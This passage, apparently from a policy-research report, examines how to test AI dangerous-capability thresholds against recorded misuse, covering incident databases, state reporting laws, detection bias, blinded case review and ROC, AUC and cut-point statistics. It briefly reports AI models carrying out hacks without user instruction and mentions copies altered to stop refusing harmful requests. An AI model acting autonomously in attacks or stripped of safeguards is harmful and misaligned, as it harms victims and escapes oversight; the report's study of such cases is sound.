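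Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named contributors had submitted about half of them, and the reports came mainly from American and European newspapers. A case covered only by a local Indonesian paper may well never be included. They also found it hard to judge from the database's information how severe the incidents were. Unlike the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor took no submissions from the public at that time.

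Developers can see far more misuse than newspapers can, but only among their own users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the insurance industry, points out that a company that invests more in detection will find more violations, so its numbers can rise while misuse stays the same. Ban counts also combine harm that happened with harm that the company prevented, and they show little about what the users were trying to do. Learning that requires closer study, such as Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts.

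Lawsuits include names, dates and a written account of the harm, but a filing is only an allegation. Trout and colleagues took their lawsuits from a database at George Washington University, where they found four disputes entered twice. The database also contains copyright cases, which have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Criminal cases are closer to the misuse being studied. Police may find a suspect's chat history on a seized computer, but that evidence can take years to reach a public courtroom.

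### What the reporting laws add

Mandatory reporting should fill some of these gaps. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review). A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

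Very little misuse is likely to reach the state this way. A biological or chemical attack is reportable only if it passes the line of 50 people or $1 billion. For cyberattacks, theft and extortion, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack that a hacker directs step by step therefore seems to fall outside the law, however much damage it does. Developers have to report only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These large models are more likely to be above a dangerous-capability cut-point, so misuse of flagged models would be better recorded than misuse of unflagged ones even if every developer complied.

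Researchers will not see the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES has to produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The summary may give the number of incidents, but it probably won't identify the models involved, which a study needs to know to place a case in its table. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit a report but doesn't give the number received. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the handling of incident information among the choices that California has to make.

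New York's RAISE Act has not yet required anyone to report anything, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring for such incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would improve the record of what models do without a user's instruction, but it would add few cases of misuse.

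### Why totals are a poor substitute

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, reviewed 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Huwyler classed 81 (61%) as misuse and 36 (27%) as unreliable outputs, such as invented facts.

The misuse category is very broad. Besides deepfakes and disinformation, it includes "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without approval, and prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. The methods section also contradicts other parts of the paper, giving the period as 2019 to 2025 and naming unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. Huwyler reports no second reviewer and no measure of agreement, so we can't easily tell how many of the 81 cases another person would have put in the same category.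 I take the 61% as a rough indication that misuse, broadly defined, makes up much of what gets reported.

Even with a perfect classification, researchers would not learn much about thresholds. The 81 incidents could involve five models or fifty, and researchers need to know which ones to do a validation study.

Trout and colleagues asked whether incidents were growing as fast as use. They built an incident index from four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combined five series, including user numbers, messages and business spending. They divided each series by its 2023 value, where one existed, and averaged the results.

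| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1.0 | 3.8 | About 100% |
| Usage index | 1.0 | 19.3 | About 350% |
| Incidents relative to use | 100% | 20% | |

Incidents nearly quadrupled, but fell by about 80% relative to use. They also fell relative to use in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that Trout and colleagues made by leaving out one or two data series. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' own disclosures, and Trout and colleagues attribute the different result partly to missing data for 2023. In their one comparison within a single company, the fall was much smaller. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold.

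Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the co-authors acknowledge the weaknesses. Three yearly data points are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies stopped and allegations in court, and businesses have reason to hide their failures. The result also does not show the absolute level of risk or how large the worst losses might be.

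The index also pools all models together, which is a problem for testing thresholds. If incidents per use fell by 80% overall, they could still have risen among the most capable models, and that rise might not be visible in the total.

### Attributing a case to a model

A study needs to trace each case of misuse to a particular model, but public records often name only the company. Agarwal and Nene compared two incident databases and found that both had a field for the developer, but the AI Incident Database had none for the name of the system. A newspaper report that mentions ChatGPT doesn't identify the model either, because OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many models.

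The best evidence is the developer's log of the conversation. A chat history on a seized computer is nearly as good if it includes the model's name and the date. An offender's recollection is weaker, and a guess based on a text's style is too unreliable to use.

Many cases will involve more than one model. If a hacker finds a software flaw with one model and writes the ransom note with another, a test of hacking ability should count the case only for the first. If both models helped with the hacking, researchers can count the case for both and then repeat the analysis without it.

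The count also needs a rule for modified copies of a model. Casper says that a search on Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 "uncensored" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. It seems fair to count misuse of such a copy against the original model, since the evaluators were supposed to test what it could do without safeguards. But Casper adds that people can train a downloaded model to improve its harmful abilities, for a few thousand dollars at most. A copy improved in this way needs its own score.

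### Unequal detection

Companies that host their models on their own computers can monitor what users ask, but developers usually cannot see how a model is used once someone has downloaded it. Casper estimates that the best downloadable models are about six months behind the best hosted ones, so flagged models will more often be hosted, and their misuse will more often be discovered.

This alone can make a threshold appear to predict misuse when it doesn't. Suppose people misuse 20 of 100 flagged models and 20 of 100 unflagged models.

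| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 100 |
| Models that people misused | 20 | 20 |
| Share of misused models detected | 90% | 30% |
| Models with documented misuse | 18 | 6 |

The true risk is 20% in both groups, but the detection rates are 90% and 30%, so the records show risks of 18% and 6%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 3, when the correct answer is 1. If there are no false reports, the recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection rates. Adding more models with the same detection rates would not correct this error and would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

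In the 40-model example, 43% of the flagged models and 8% of the unflagged ones have recorded misuse. Dividing by the same detection rates gives estimated true risks of about 48% and 26%. The risk would still be higher for flagged models, but by much less than in the records. If detection were 90% for flagged models, the difference would vanish only if detection for unflagged models were as low as 16%. Researchers can publish this calculation without knowing the true detection rates and let readers judge whether 16% is plausible.

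Counts can also understate misuse of hosted models relative to downloaded ones. A company may find misuse of its hosted model and not disclose it, while police publicise a case involving a downloaded model.

One remedy is to compare only models that the same company hosts and monitors in the same way, though this leaves out many relevant models. Another is to estimate the developers' detection rate by comparing their records with a second source. If police uncover 20 misused models, and the developers had already recorded misuse of 15 of them, the developers' detection rate is roughly 75%. This works only if the police did not learn of the cases from the developers, and if the cases that police find are no easier for developers to spot than the rest.

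### Judging the cases

Someone has to read each case and decide whether it counts as misuse. A reviewer who knows that a model scored high on a dangerous-capability test may be quicker to believe that it helped with a crime. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge whether a patient's illness is a side effect of a drug, so they often don't tell reviewers which patients took it. A study of misuse can similarly hide the models' scores from its reviewers.

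1. The researchers write down the criteria, with examples of borderline cases, before anyone reads the files.
2. One person merges duplicate reports and prepares a file on each case, replacing the model's name with a code and removing its score, release date and safety status.
3. Two reviewers read the files separately. They judge whether a person deliberately used AI to do harm, how far the case went, how severe it was, which capability it involved and whether the AI made a difference.
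4. For each question they answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", or choose from a fixed scale that includes "uncertain", and they note what evidence is missing.
5. The researchers measure agreement before the reviewers discuss anything. A third reviewer, who doesn't know the scores either, then looks at the disagreements and may leave a case as uncertain.

Someone other than the reviewers should decide which model each case involves, because this requires seeing the names. That person should not see the scores either. Reviewers will sometimes recognise a famous case despite the code, and should record when they do.

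Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people who guess will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 cases, ignoring "uncertain" for simplicity, and both say "misuse" for 52 and "not misuse" for 32. They agree on 84%. Each said "misuse" for 60 cases, so they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.67. If kappa is low, the researchers should clarify the criteria and have new reviewers judge the cases from the start.

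Researchers then run the analysis twice, once counting the uncertain cases as misuse and once excluding them. In the 40-model example, six flagged models have documented misuse. If the only case for one of those six were uncertain, the PPV would be 43% with that case and 36% without it.

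## Computing and reading the ROC curve, AUC and risk ratio

Once reviewers have judged the cases, the researchers can match each model's score with its outcome. The share of models that the cut-point classified correctly can be a misleading summary, because clearing every model may score higher. In the 40-model example, the cut-point classified 30 models correctly, or 75%, while clearing all 40 untested would have been correct for 80%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the tools that courts use to predict reoffending, warns against this measure for the same reason. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

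The measures below avoid this problem, but each one measures something different, so the same 40 models can give a strong result on one and a mediocre result on another.

### From a ranked list to a curve

A cut-point that flags 14 models is one of many the researchers could have used. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots them all, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Among models without documented misuse, the false positive rate is the share that the cut-point flags, which equals 100% minus the specificity.

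To draw the curve, the researchers first rank the models from highest score to lowest. In the example, the eight misused models rank 1st, 3rd, 4th, 7th, 9th, 12th, 19th and 32nd, and no two models have the same score. The line starts at the bottom left corner of the graph, where the cut-point is so high that it flags nothing. The researchers then lower the cut-point one model at a time. The line goes up by one eighth each time they flag a misused model and right by one thirty-second each time they flag one of the other 32. So it starts with a step up, a step right and two steps up, and it reaches the top right corner after 40 steps.

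| Models flagged | Misused models among them | Others among them | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Top 4 | 3 | 1 | 37.5% | 3% |
| Top 9 | 5 | 4 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Top 14 | 6 | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Top 19 | 7 | 12 | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Top 32 | 8 | 24 | 100% | 75% |
| All 40 | 8 | 32 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect test would give an ROC curve that runs up the left edge and then along the top. If scores were unrelated to misuse, the curve would stay close to the diagonal.

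The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) points out that changing the units of a medical marker leaves its curve unchanged, so doctors can compare markers measured in different units. Researchers can likewise plot a test scored by tasks solved and one scored by difficulty level on the same graph, as long as every model took both.

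### AUC as a count of pairs

In radiology, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan from a sick patient looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen scan from a healthy one (Hanley and McNeil, 1982, *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*).

With eight misused models and 32 others, there are 8 × 32 = 256 pairs that contain one of each. A pair is in the right order if the misused model has the higher score, and a tie counts as half. Counting the pairs in the wrong order is quicker. From highest-ranked to lowest, the misused models have 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 24 of the 32 others above them, so 51 pairs are in the wrong order. The other 205 are in the right order, and 205 / 256 is 0.80. The area under the curve is the same because the curve's steps divide the graph into 256 equal rectangles, one for each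 pair, and 205 of them lie under the curve.

Nearly half of the wrong pairs involve the model ranked 32nd. If the reviewers decided that its case was not misuse after all, the AUC would rise to 0.88.

Ties also affect the AUC. If the researchers knew only which models were flagged, all the flagged models would tie with each other, and the AUC would fall to 0.75. Hanley and McNeil had the same difficulty with a radiologist who rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUC of 0.893, whereas fitting a smooth curve gave 0.911. In AI evaluation, coarse capability levels produce ties, and so does a benchmark on which all the best models score 100%.

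### How far to trust an AUC of 0.80

The standard error measures how much the AUC would typically vary between samples of this size. In Hanley and McNeil's formula, A is the AUC, m is the number of misused models and n is the number of others:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n)}

Q1 is the chance that two randomly chosen misused models both outscore a randomly chosen other model. Q2 is the chance that one misused model outscores two randomly chosen others. Researchers can count both from the data or use the approximations Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A). With an AUC of 0.80, these give 0.667 and 0.711, so the standard error is √[(0.160 + 0.187 + 2.204) / 256], or about 0.10. (Counting from the ranked list gives 0.09.)

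The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.6 to 1.0. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a test only slightly better than chance to a nearly perfect one.

Even this interval is slightly inaccurate. The 256 pairs overlap heavily, because each misused model appears in 32 of them. A standard error of 0.10 is what 16 independent pairs would give. About three of those 16 would be in the wrong order, and Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when that number is below five. Treating the result as 16 independent pairs with 80% in the right order gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.95.

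Adding more models that nobody misused would barely reduce the standard error. With 1,000 of them instead of 32, and still only eight misused models, it would be 0.094.

Showing that one test predicts better than another takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if each test is given to a separate group, each group needs 176 sick and 176 healthy people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Giving both tests to the same AI models would require fewer models, but nobody has close to 176 misused models.

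### Three ratios from one table

The AUC uses the whole ranking. To assess the cut-point they chose, the researchers use the four counts. Of the 14 flagged models, six were misused and eight were not. Of the 26 unflagged models, two were misused and 24 were not.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | How many times as high is the risk of misuse for flagged models as for unflagged ones? | (6/14) / (2/26) | 5.6 | 1.3 to 24 |
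| Odds ratio | How many times as high are the odds of misuse? | (6/8) / (2/24) | 9 | 1.5 to 54 |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times as likely is a misused model to be flagged as a model that was not misused? | (6/8) / (8/32) | 3 | 1.5 to 6.2 |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three results, so readers learn little from a figure like "nine times" unless they know the baseline.

Researchers calculate the interval for the risk ratio on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 5.6 is 1.72, and its standard error is √(1/6 − 1/14 + 1/2 − 1/26), or 0.75. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval of 1.3 to 24. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/2, because only two unflagged models were misused. The risk ratio would have been 11 with one such model and 3.7 with three. It is the easiest measure to explain to a policymaker, though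 it doesn't show whether the extra capability caused the extra misuse.

Odds compare the number of models that people misused with the number they did not. Here they are 6 to 8 among flagged models and 2 to 24 among unflagged ones, which gives an odds ratio of 9. Few people think in odds, so readers may mistake this for a risk ratio and overestimate the difference. The odds ratio is useful when researchers start from known cases of misuse and then pick models for comparison. Suppose they keep all eight misused models but sample only eight of the other 32, and the sample is representative, with two flagged models and six unflagged. The odds ratio is still (6/2) / (2/6) = 9, but the apparent risk ratio drops from 5.6 to (6/8) / (2/8) = 3, because the researchers chose how common misuse would be in their sample. This kind of sampling also does not change sensitivity or the false positive rate,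 as Pepe and colleagues note, but it does change predictive values.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result changes the odds that a model will be misused. Before the test, those odds are 8 to 32, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%, which is the same as the positive predictive value. For an unflagged model, the likelihood ratio is 25% / 75%, or one third, which reduces the odds to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. In another set of models with rarer misuse, researchers could start from lower odds and use the same multipliers, provided that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

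### Why a large ratio can go with poor classification

Epidemiologists would call a risk ratio of 5.6 large, but flagging only the top model in the ranking also gives 5.6 and misses seven of the eight misused models. People misused that top model (a risk of 100%) and seven of the other 39 (a risk of 18%). Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985), in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, made the general point for genetic screening that even a very large relative risk doesn't determine sensitivity or positive predictive value.

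Few medical researchers realise how strongly a risk factor must be associated with a disease to be useful for screening, according to *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?* (Wald, Hackshaw and Frost, 1999). In a hypothetical case where misuse is rare and scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for misused models and one for the rest, the odds of misuse could be five times as high in the top fifth of scores as in the bottom fifth. A cut-point that falsely flagged 5% of the models that weren't misused would still catch only about 14% of the misused ones.

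Pepe and colleagues make the same argument with a formula. The odds ratio equals the odds that a test catches a case, divided by the odds that it wrongly flags a non-case. With an odds ratio of 3 and a false positive rate of 10%, the test catches 25% of cases. To catch 80% at the same odds ratio, it would have to flag almost 60% of non-cases. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (2009) extends the calculation to much larger odds ratios.

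| Odds ratio | Non-cases wrongly flagged if the test catches 80% of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.86 |

Even a high odds ratio does not determine a test's sensitivity or false positive rate. A test that catches 55% of cases and wrongly flags 2.4% of non-cases has an odds ratio of about 50, and so does one that catches 97.6% of cases and wrongly flags 45% of non-cases. Researchers who publish an odds ratio should therefore also publish the sensitivity and the false positive rate.

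A defender of thresholds could reply that nobody needs to predict whether each model will be misused. Pepe and colleagues accept a version of this argument for medicine, where a marker with a relative risk of 3 can identify a group worth targeting for prevention. If account monitoring is little burden, it may make sense to require it for a group of models with several times the usual risk, even though most of them would never have been misused. The reply is weaker when the response is to delay a release, because each false alarm is then a much greater burden. It also doesn't justify treating unflagged models as safe, since flagged models can have a high risk even when most misuse involves unflagged ones.

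A second test can also add little to prediction even when it has its own association with the outcome. Pepe and colleagues give an example with two blood markers for pancreatic cancer. After they accounted for the better marker, the other still had an odds ratio of 2.54, with a p-value of 0.002. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the better marker alone detected 68% of cancers, and the two together detected 71%. A specialised biology evaluation could add just as little to a general capability score that developers already have.

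### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, including cut-points that no developer would use, such as one that flags 32 of 40 models. An AUC of 0.80 therefore does not show where the cut-point lies.

Two tests can also have the same AUC but suit different purposes. Test A is the test in the example. On another test, Test B, the eight misused models rank 7th to 11th and 13th to 15th. As with Test A, 51 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is also 0.80.

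| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misused models among the top 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Misused models among the top 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Models a developer must flag to catch all eight | 32 | 15 |

Test B is much better for ruling models out, because a developer could use it to clear 25 models without missing a misused one. An institute with staff to investigate only four models should prefer Test A. The AUCs don't show this difference, so researchers should publish the curves too.

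The AUC measures discrimination (how well a test ranks models), not calibration (whether stated probabilities match what happens). If a calibrated forecaster gives each model in a group a 10% chance of misuse, about 10% of them will be misused. Suppose a forecaster turns the 40 scores into probabilities that add up to eight, the true number of cases, and then halves every probability. The forecast drops to four cases, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

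*BIMS-GA*, a study of markers for pancreatic cancer, compared five statistical methods for turning the markers into a probability of disease. Logistic regression gave well-calibrated probabilities and two other methods did not, although the three methods' AUCs differed by less than 0.05. Calibration matters for a dangerous-capability score once someone converts the score into a probability of misuse, as a company might do to estimate expected harm. The conversion is necessary because a model that solves 60% of hacking tasks doesn't have a 60% chance of being misused.

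### Precision–recall curves and rare outcomes

A precision–recall curve plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity). Researchers usually summarise it by average precision, an estimate of the area under the curve. They calculate the precision at each misused model in the ranking, then average these values. Test A's values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/7, 5/9, 6/12, 7/19 and 8/32, which average 0.58. Test B's average is 0.38. A random ranking of these 40 models would average about 0.27, and in a much larger set it would average close to the base rate of 0.20.

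Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when the outcome is rare. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) gives the usual reason, that the curve ignores true negatives. If 10 of 1,000 models are misused, a false positive rate of 5% looks small on an ROC curve, but it means about 50 false alarms and at most 10 hits, so precision is at most about 17%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general preference for the precision–recall area when positives are rare in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of this preference, and found that papers often state it without a citation or cite work that doesn't argue for it. They also prove that the two measures differ because they weight ranking errors differently, not because positives are rare. Correcting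 the order of two neighbouring models raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision–recall area more near the top. In Test A, swapping the models ranked 2nd and 3rd raises average precision by 0.042, while swapping the 31st and 32nd raises it by 0.001. Either swap raises the AUC by 1/256, or about 0.004.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which errors do the most harm. Average precision suits the institute that can investigate only four models. It is a bad guide for ruling out, where the worst error is a misused model far down the list. Here it scores Test A above Test B, although a developer who wants to rule models out should prefer Test B.

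Pooling kinds of misuse with very different base rates can also hide a test's poor performance on the rarer kinds. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and found that optimising the precision–recall area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. Their results on real data were mixed where the groups' base rates were close together. If a study pooled hacking with rarer biological misuse, a test could score well by ranking the hacking cases correctly, even if it ranked the biological ones badly.

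*Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision–recall curves are imprecise in small samples and when cases are rare, which are the conditions that lead people to use them. McDermott and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, though precision at the chosen cut-point is still worth publishing. With only eight misused models, the researchers can also publish all eight ranks, so that readers can calculate the area under either curve.

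### How criminal risk assessment compares

American courts have for years used statistical tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six such tools and judged their predictive validity typically good to excellent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

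So a "good" tool in this field ranks roughly two pairs in three correctly. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-point with a 5% false positive rate would flag between 13% and 22% of the people who go on to miss court or reoffend. The invented AUC of 0.80 is higher than any of these results, but its interval covers their whole range, from 0.64 to 0.73.

The pretrial figures are more trustworthy because courts process enough people for researchers to follow thousands of cases. In a study of 5,000 defendants, of whom 1,000 reoffended, an AUC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.01, a tenth of the standard error in the 40-model example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which AUCs for sentencing tools ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 among studies with more than 500 people.

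Courts also record whether each released defendant appeared on the court date. Rearrest is a less reliable outcome because police don't catch everyone, but each arrest is at least linked to a named person. AI researchers have no such records, and for most models they know only that nobody has reported misuse.

Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few pretrial validation studies report calibration, so a judge may know that one defendant is riskier than another without knowing how risky either is. AI researchers could avoid this gap by reporting calibration from the start.

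## Choosing a cut-point without overstating its accuracy

Before seeing any outcomes, the researchers in the 40-model example fixed a cut-point that flags 14 models. In many medical studies, researchers instead collect scores and outcomes first, then look for the cut-point that best separates the sick from the healthy. This is a reasonable way to find a cut-point to try on the next set of patients. But the cut-point will usually look more accurate on the data used to choose it than it will be on new patients.

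### Rules for picking a cut-point

Maximising the Youden index is by far the most common way to choose a cut-point in studies of depression questionnaires, according to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024). The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. On an ROC curve, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal. A perfect cut-point has an index of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an index of 0.

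The table gives the index for several cut-points in the 40-model example. The last two columns give the net benefit, a measure that also accounts for costs.

| Models flagged | Misused models missed | False alarms | Youden index | Net benefit, a miss counts 9 times | Net benefit, a miss counts 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Top 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
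| Top 14 (fixed in advance) | 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| Top 19 | 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.142 | 0.159 |
| Top 32 | 0 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.168 |
| All 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.158 |

Flagging 12 models gives the highest Youden index. Flagging 9, 14 or 19 models gives an index of 0.50 in each case, but misses three, two and one of the misused models respectively. A developer worried about biological attacks would be unlikely to consider these three cut-points equally good.

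The index also weights missed misuse against false alarms, in a ratio that nobody chose and that depends on the share of models misused. Each of the eight misused models makes up one eighth of the sensitivity, and each of the other 32 makes up one thirty-second of the specificity, so missing one misused model lowers the index as much as four false alarms do. If only 1% of models were misused, one miss would lower it as much as 99 false alarms.

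Another rule is to require a certain sensitivity and take the highest cut-point that achieves it. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for dangerous or fast-growing diseases, even if it produces many false positives, and high specificity where the treatment is risky. In the example, requiring 80% sensitivity means flagging 19 models. Raising the requirement to 90% means catching all eight misused models, which takes 32 flags because the one misused model not yet flagged ranks 32nd.

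Net benefit makes the costs explicit. Suppose a missed misuse counts r times as much as a false alarm:

Net benefit = (misused models flagged − false alarms / r) / number of models

If r is 9, the cut-point fixed in advance has a net benefit of (6 − 8/9) / 40, or 0.128. Safeguarding every model gives (8 − 32/9) / 40, or 0.111, and safeguarding none gives zero, so the cut-point is the best of these three policies. If r is 19, the cut-point gives 0.139 and safeguarding every model gives 0.158, so the developer would do better to safeguard every model. Safeguarding every model becomes better than using the cut-point when r exceeds 12, because safeguarding the 26 unflagged models as well would catch two more misused models but add 24 false alarms.

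If people disagree about r, they can plot net benefit over a range of values, which medical statisticians call decision curve analysis. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, suggest averaging only over the range that experts find plausible. They also prove that if a score is a calibrated probability, r alone determines the best cut-point, so nobody needs to search the outcomes for one. With r = 9, a developer should safeguard any model with at least a 10% chance of misuse, since one hit then makes up for nine false alarms. Dangerous-capability scores aren't calibrated probabilities of misuse, though, so researchers can't yet choose a cut-point this way.

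The choice of rule can change a test's behaviour a great deal. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, in *Implementation of a Net Benefit Parameter in ROC Curve Decision Thresholds*, compared two rules on three AI models that read mammograms. With the Youden index, sensitivity was 72% at most and specificity at least 75%. With their version of net benefit, sensitivity reached 99%, but specificity fell as low as 48%. (Their abstract also claims a threefold reduction in false positives, which is hard to square with a lower specificity.)

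Net benefit has two weaknesses when applied to misuse. It counts a success for the developer whenever the cut-point flags a misused model, which assumes that the safeguards would have worked. It also applies one r to every kind of misuse. Researchers could calculate net benefit separately for each kind, but with only eight cases they would soon have just one or two per kind.

### Why the best cut-point looks too good

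If a test's scores are unrelated to misuse, its Youden index at a cut-point fixed in advance will average zero and will be above zero about as often as below. But a researcher who tries every cut-point and keeps the best one will almost always get an index above zero by chance.

We can calculate how large this effect is, because the best Youden index over all cut-points is a standard quantity in statistics, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, in this case the share of misused models and the share of other models that score at or above each value. For a worthless score, with m misused models and n others, the chance that the best index is at least d is approximately

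exp[−2d² × mn / (m + n)]

With eight misused models and 32 others, mn / (m + n) is 6.4, so the chance that a worthless test has a cut-point with a Youden index of d or more is exp(−12.8d²). That chance is one half when d is about 0.23, which could mean a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 61%. With ten times as many models of each kind, d would be 0.07. The formula is a large-sample approximation, but it is fairly accurate here, since an exact count of the possible rankings gives 0.22 instead of 0.23.

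Searching for the best cut-point also weakens the evidence a given result provides. At the cut-point fixed in advance, the example has a Youden index of 0.50. If the score were unrelated to misuse, 14 models picked at random would include six or more of the eight misused ones about 1.4% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.014. If a researcher had instead tried every cut-point and 0.50 was the best index among them, the p-value would be about 0.04 by the large-sample formula and 0.03 by the exact count. The table of hits and misses would be the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the researcher chose the cut-point to tell which p-value is right.

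### What happened in medicine

Decades ago, cancer researchers studying whether a tumour marker predicts survival would try each value of the marker as a cut-point, compare the patients above it with those below, and publish the smallest p-value. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) showed in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* that this method finds a "significant" effect about 40% of the time when the marker is unrelated to survival, instead of the intended 5%. A p-value of 0.002 from such a search is about as strong as a p-value of 0.05 from a single cut-point chosen in advance.

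Researchers kept choosing cut-points this way despite the warning. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, looked quickly through a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three studies that used the method or probably did. One had reported p-values of 0.022 and 0.003 for two markers, which became 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. Altman noted that the bias carries over when researchers put the chosen cut-point into a larger statistical model. The marker then seems to matter more than established risk factors, which researchers had not tuned in the same way.

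Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher demonstrated the problem in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, using data on 109 breast cancer patients that also appeared in the 1994 paper. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. Patients above the best cut-point had 2.4 times the risk of a relapse, a second cancer or death, with a p-value of 0.007. Correcting for the search raised the p-value to 0.12. They then shuffled the marker values randomly among the patients 100 times, which removed any real relationship, and searched for the best cut-point each time. These searches produced 44 "significant" results before correction and five after it, the number expected by chance.

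A post hoc search for a cut-point distorts the results most when the marker is weak. In simulations, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time when the marker had no effect, but at least 94% of the time when it raised the risk by 65% or more. The search would therefore cause little distortion for a dangerous-capability test that predicted misuse very well, but researchers studying 40 models can't assume in advance that they have such a test.

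Diagnostic tests have the same weakness. Ewald reported the bias in *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research* (2006). Two years later, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues examined its size and ways to reduce it in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*. According to Levis and colleagues, both studies were simulations based on assumed distributions of scores, and both found exaggerated accuracy, especially in small samples.

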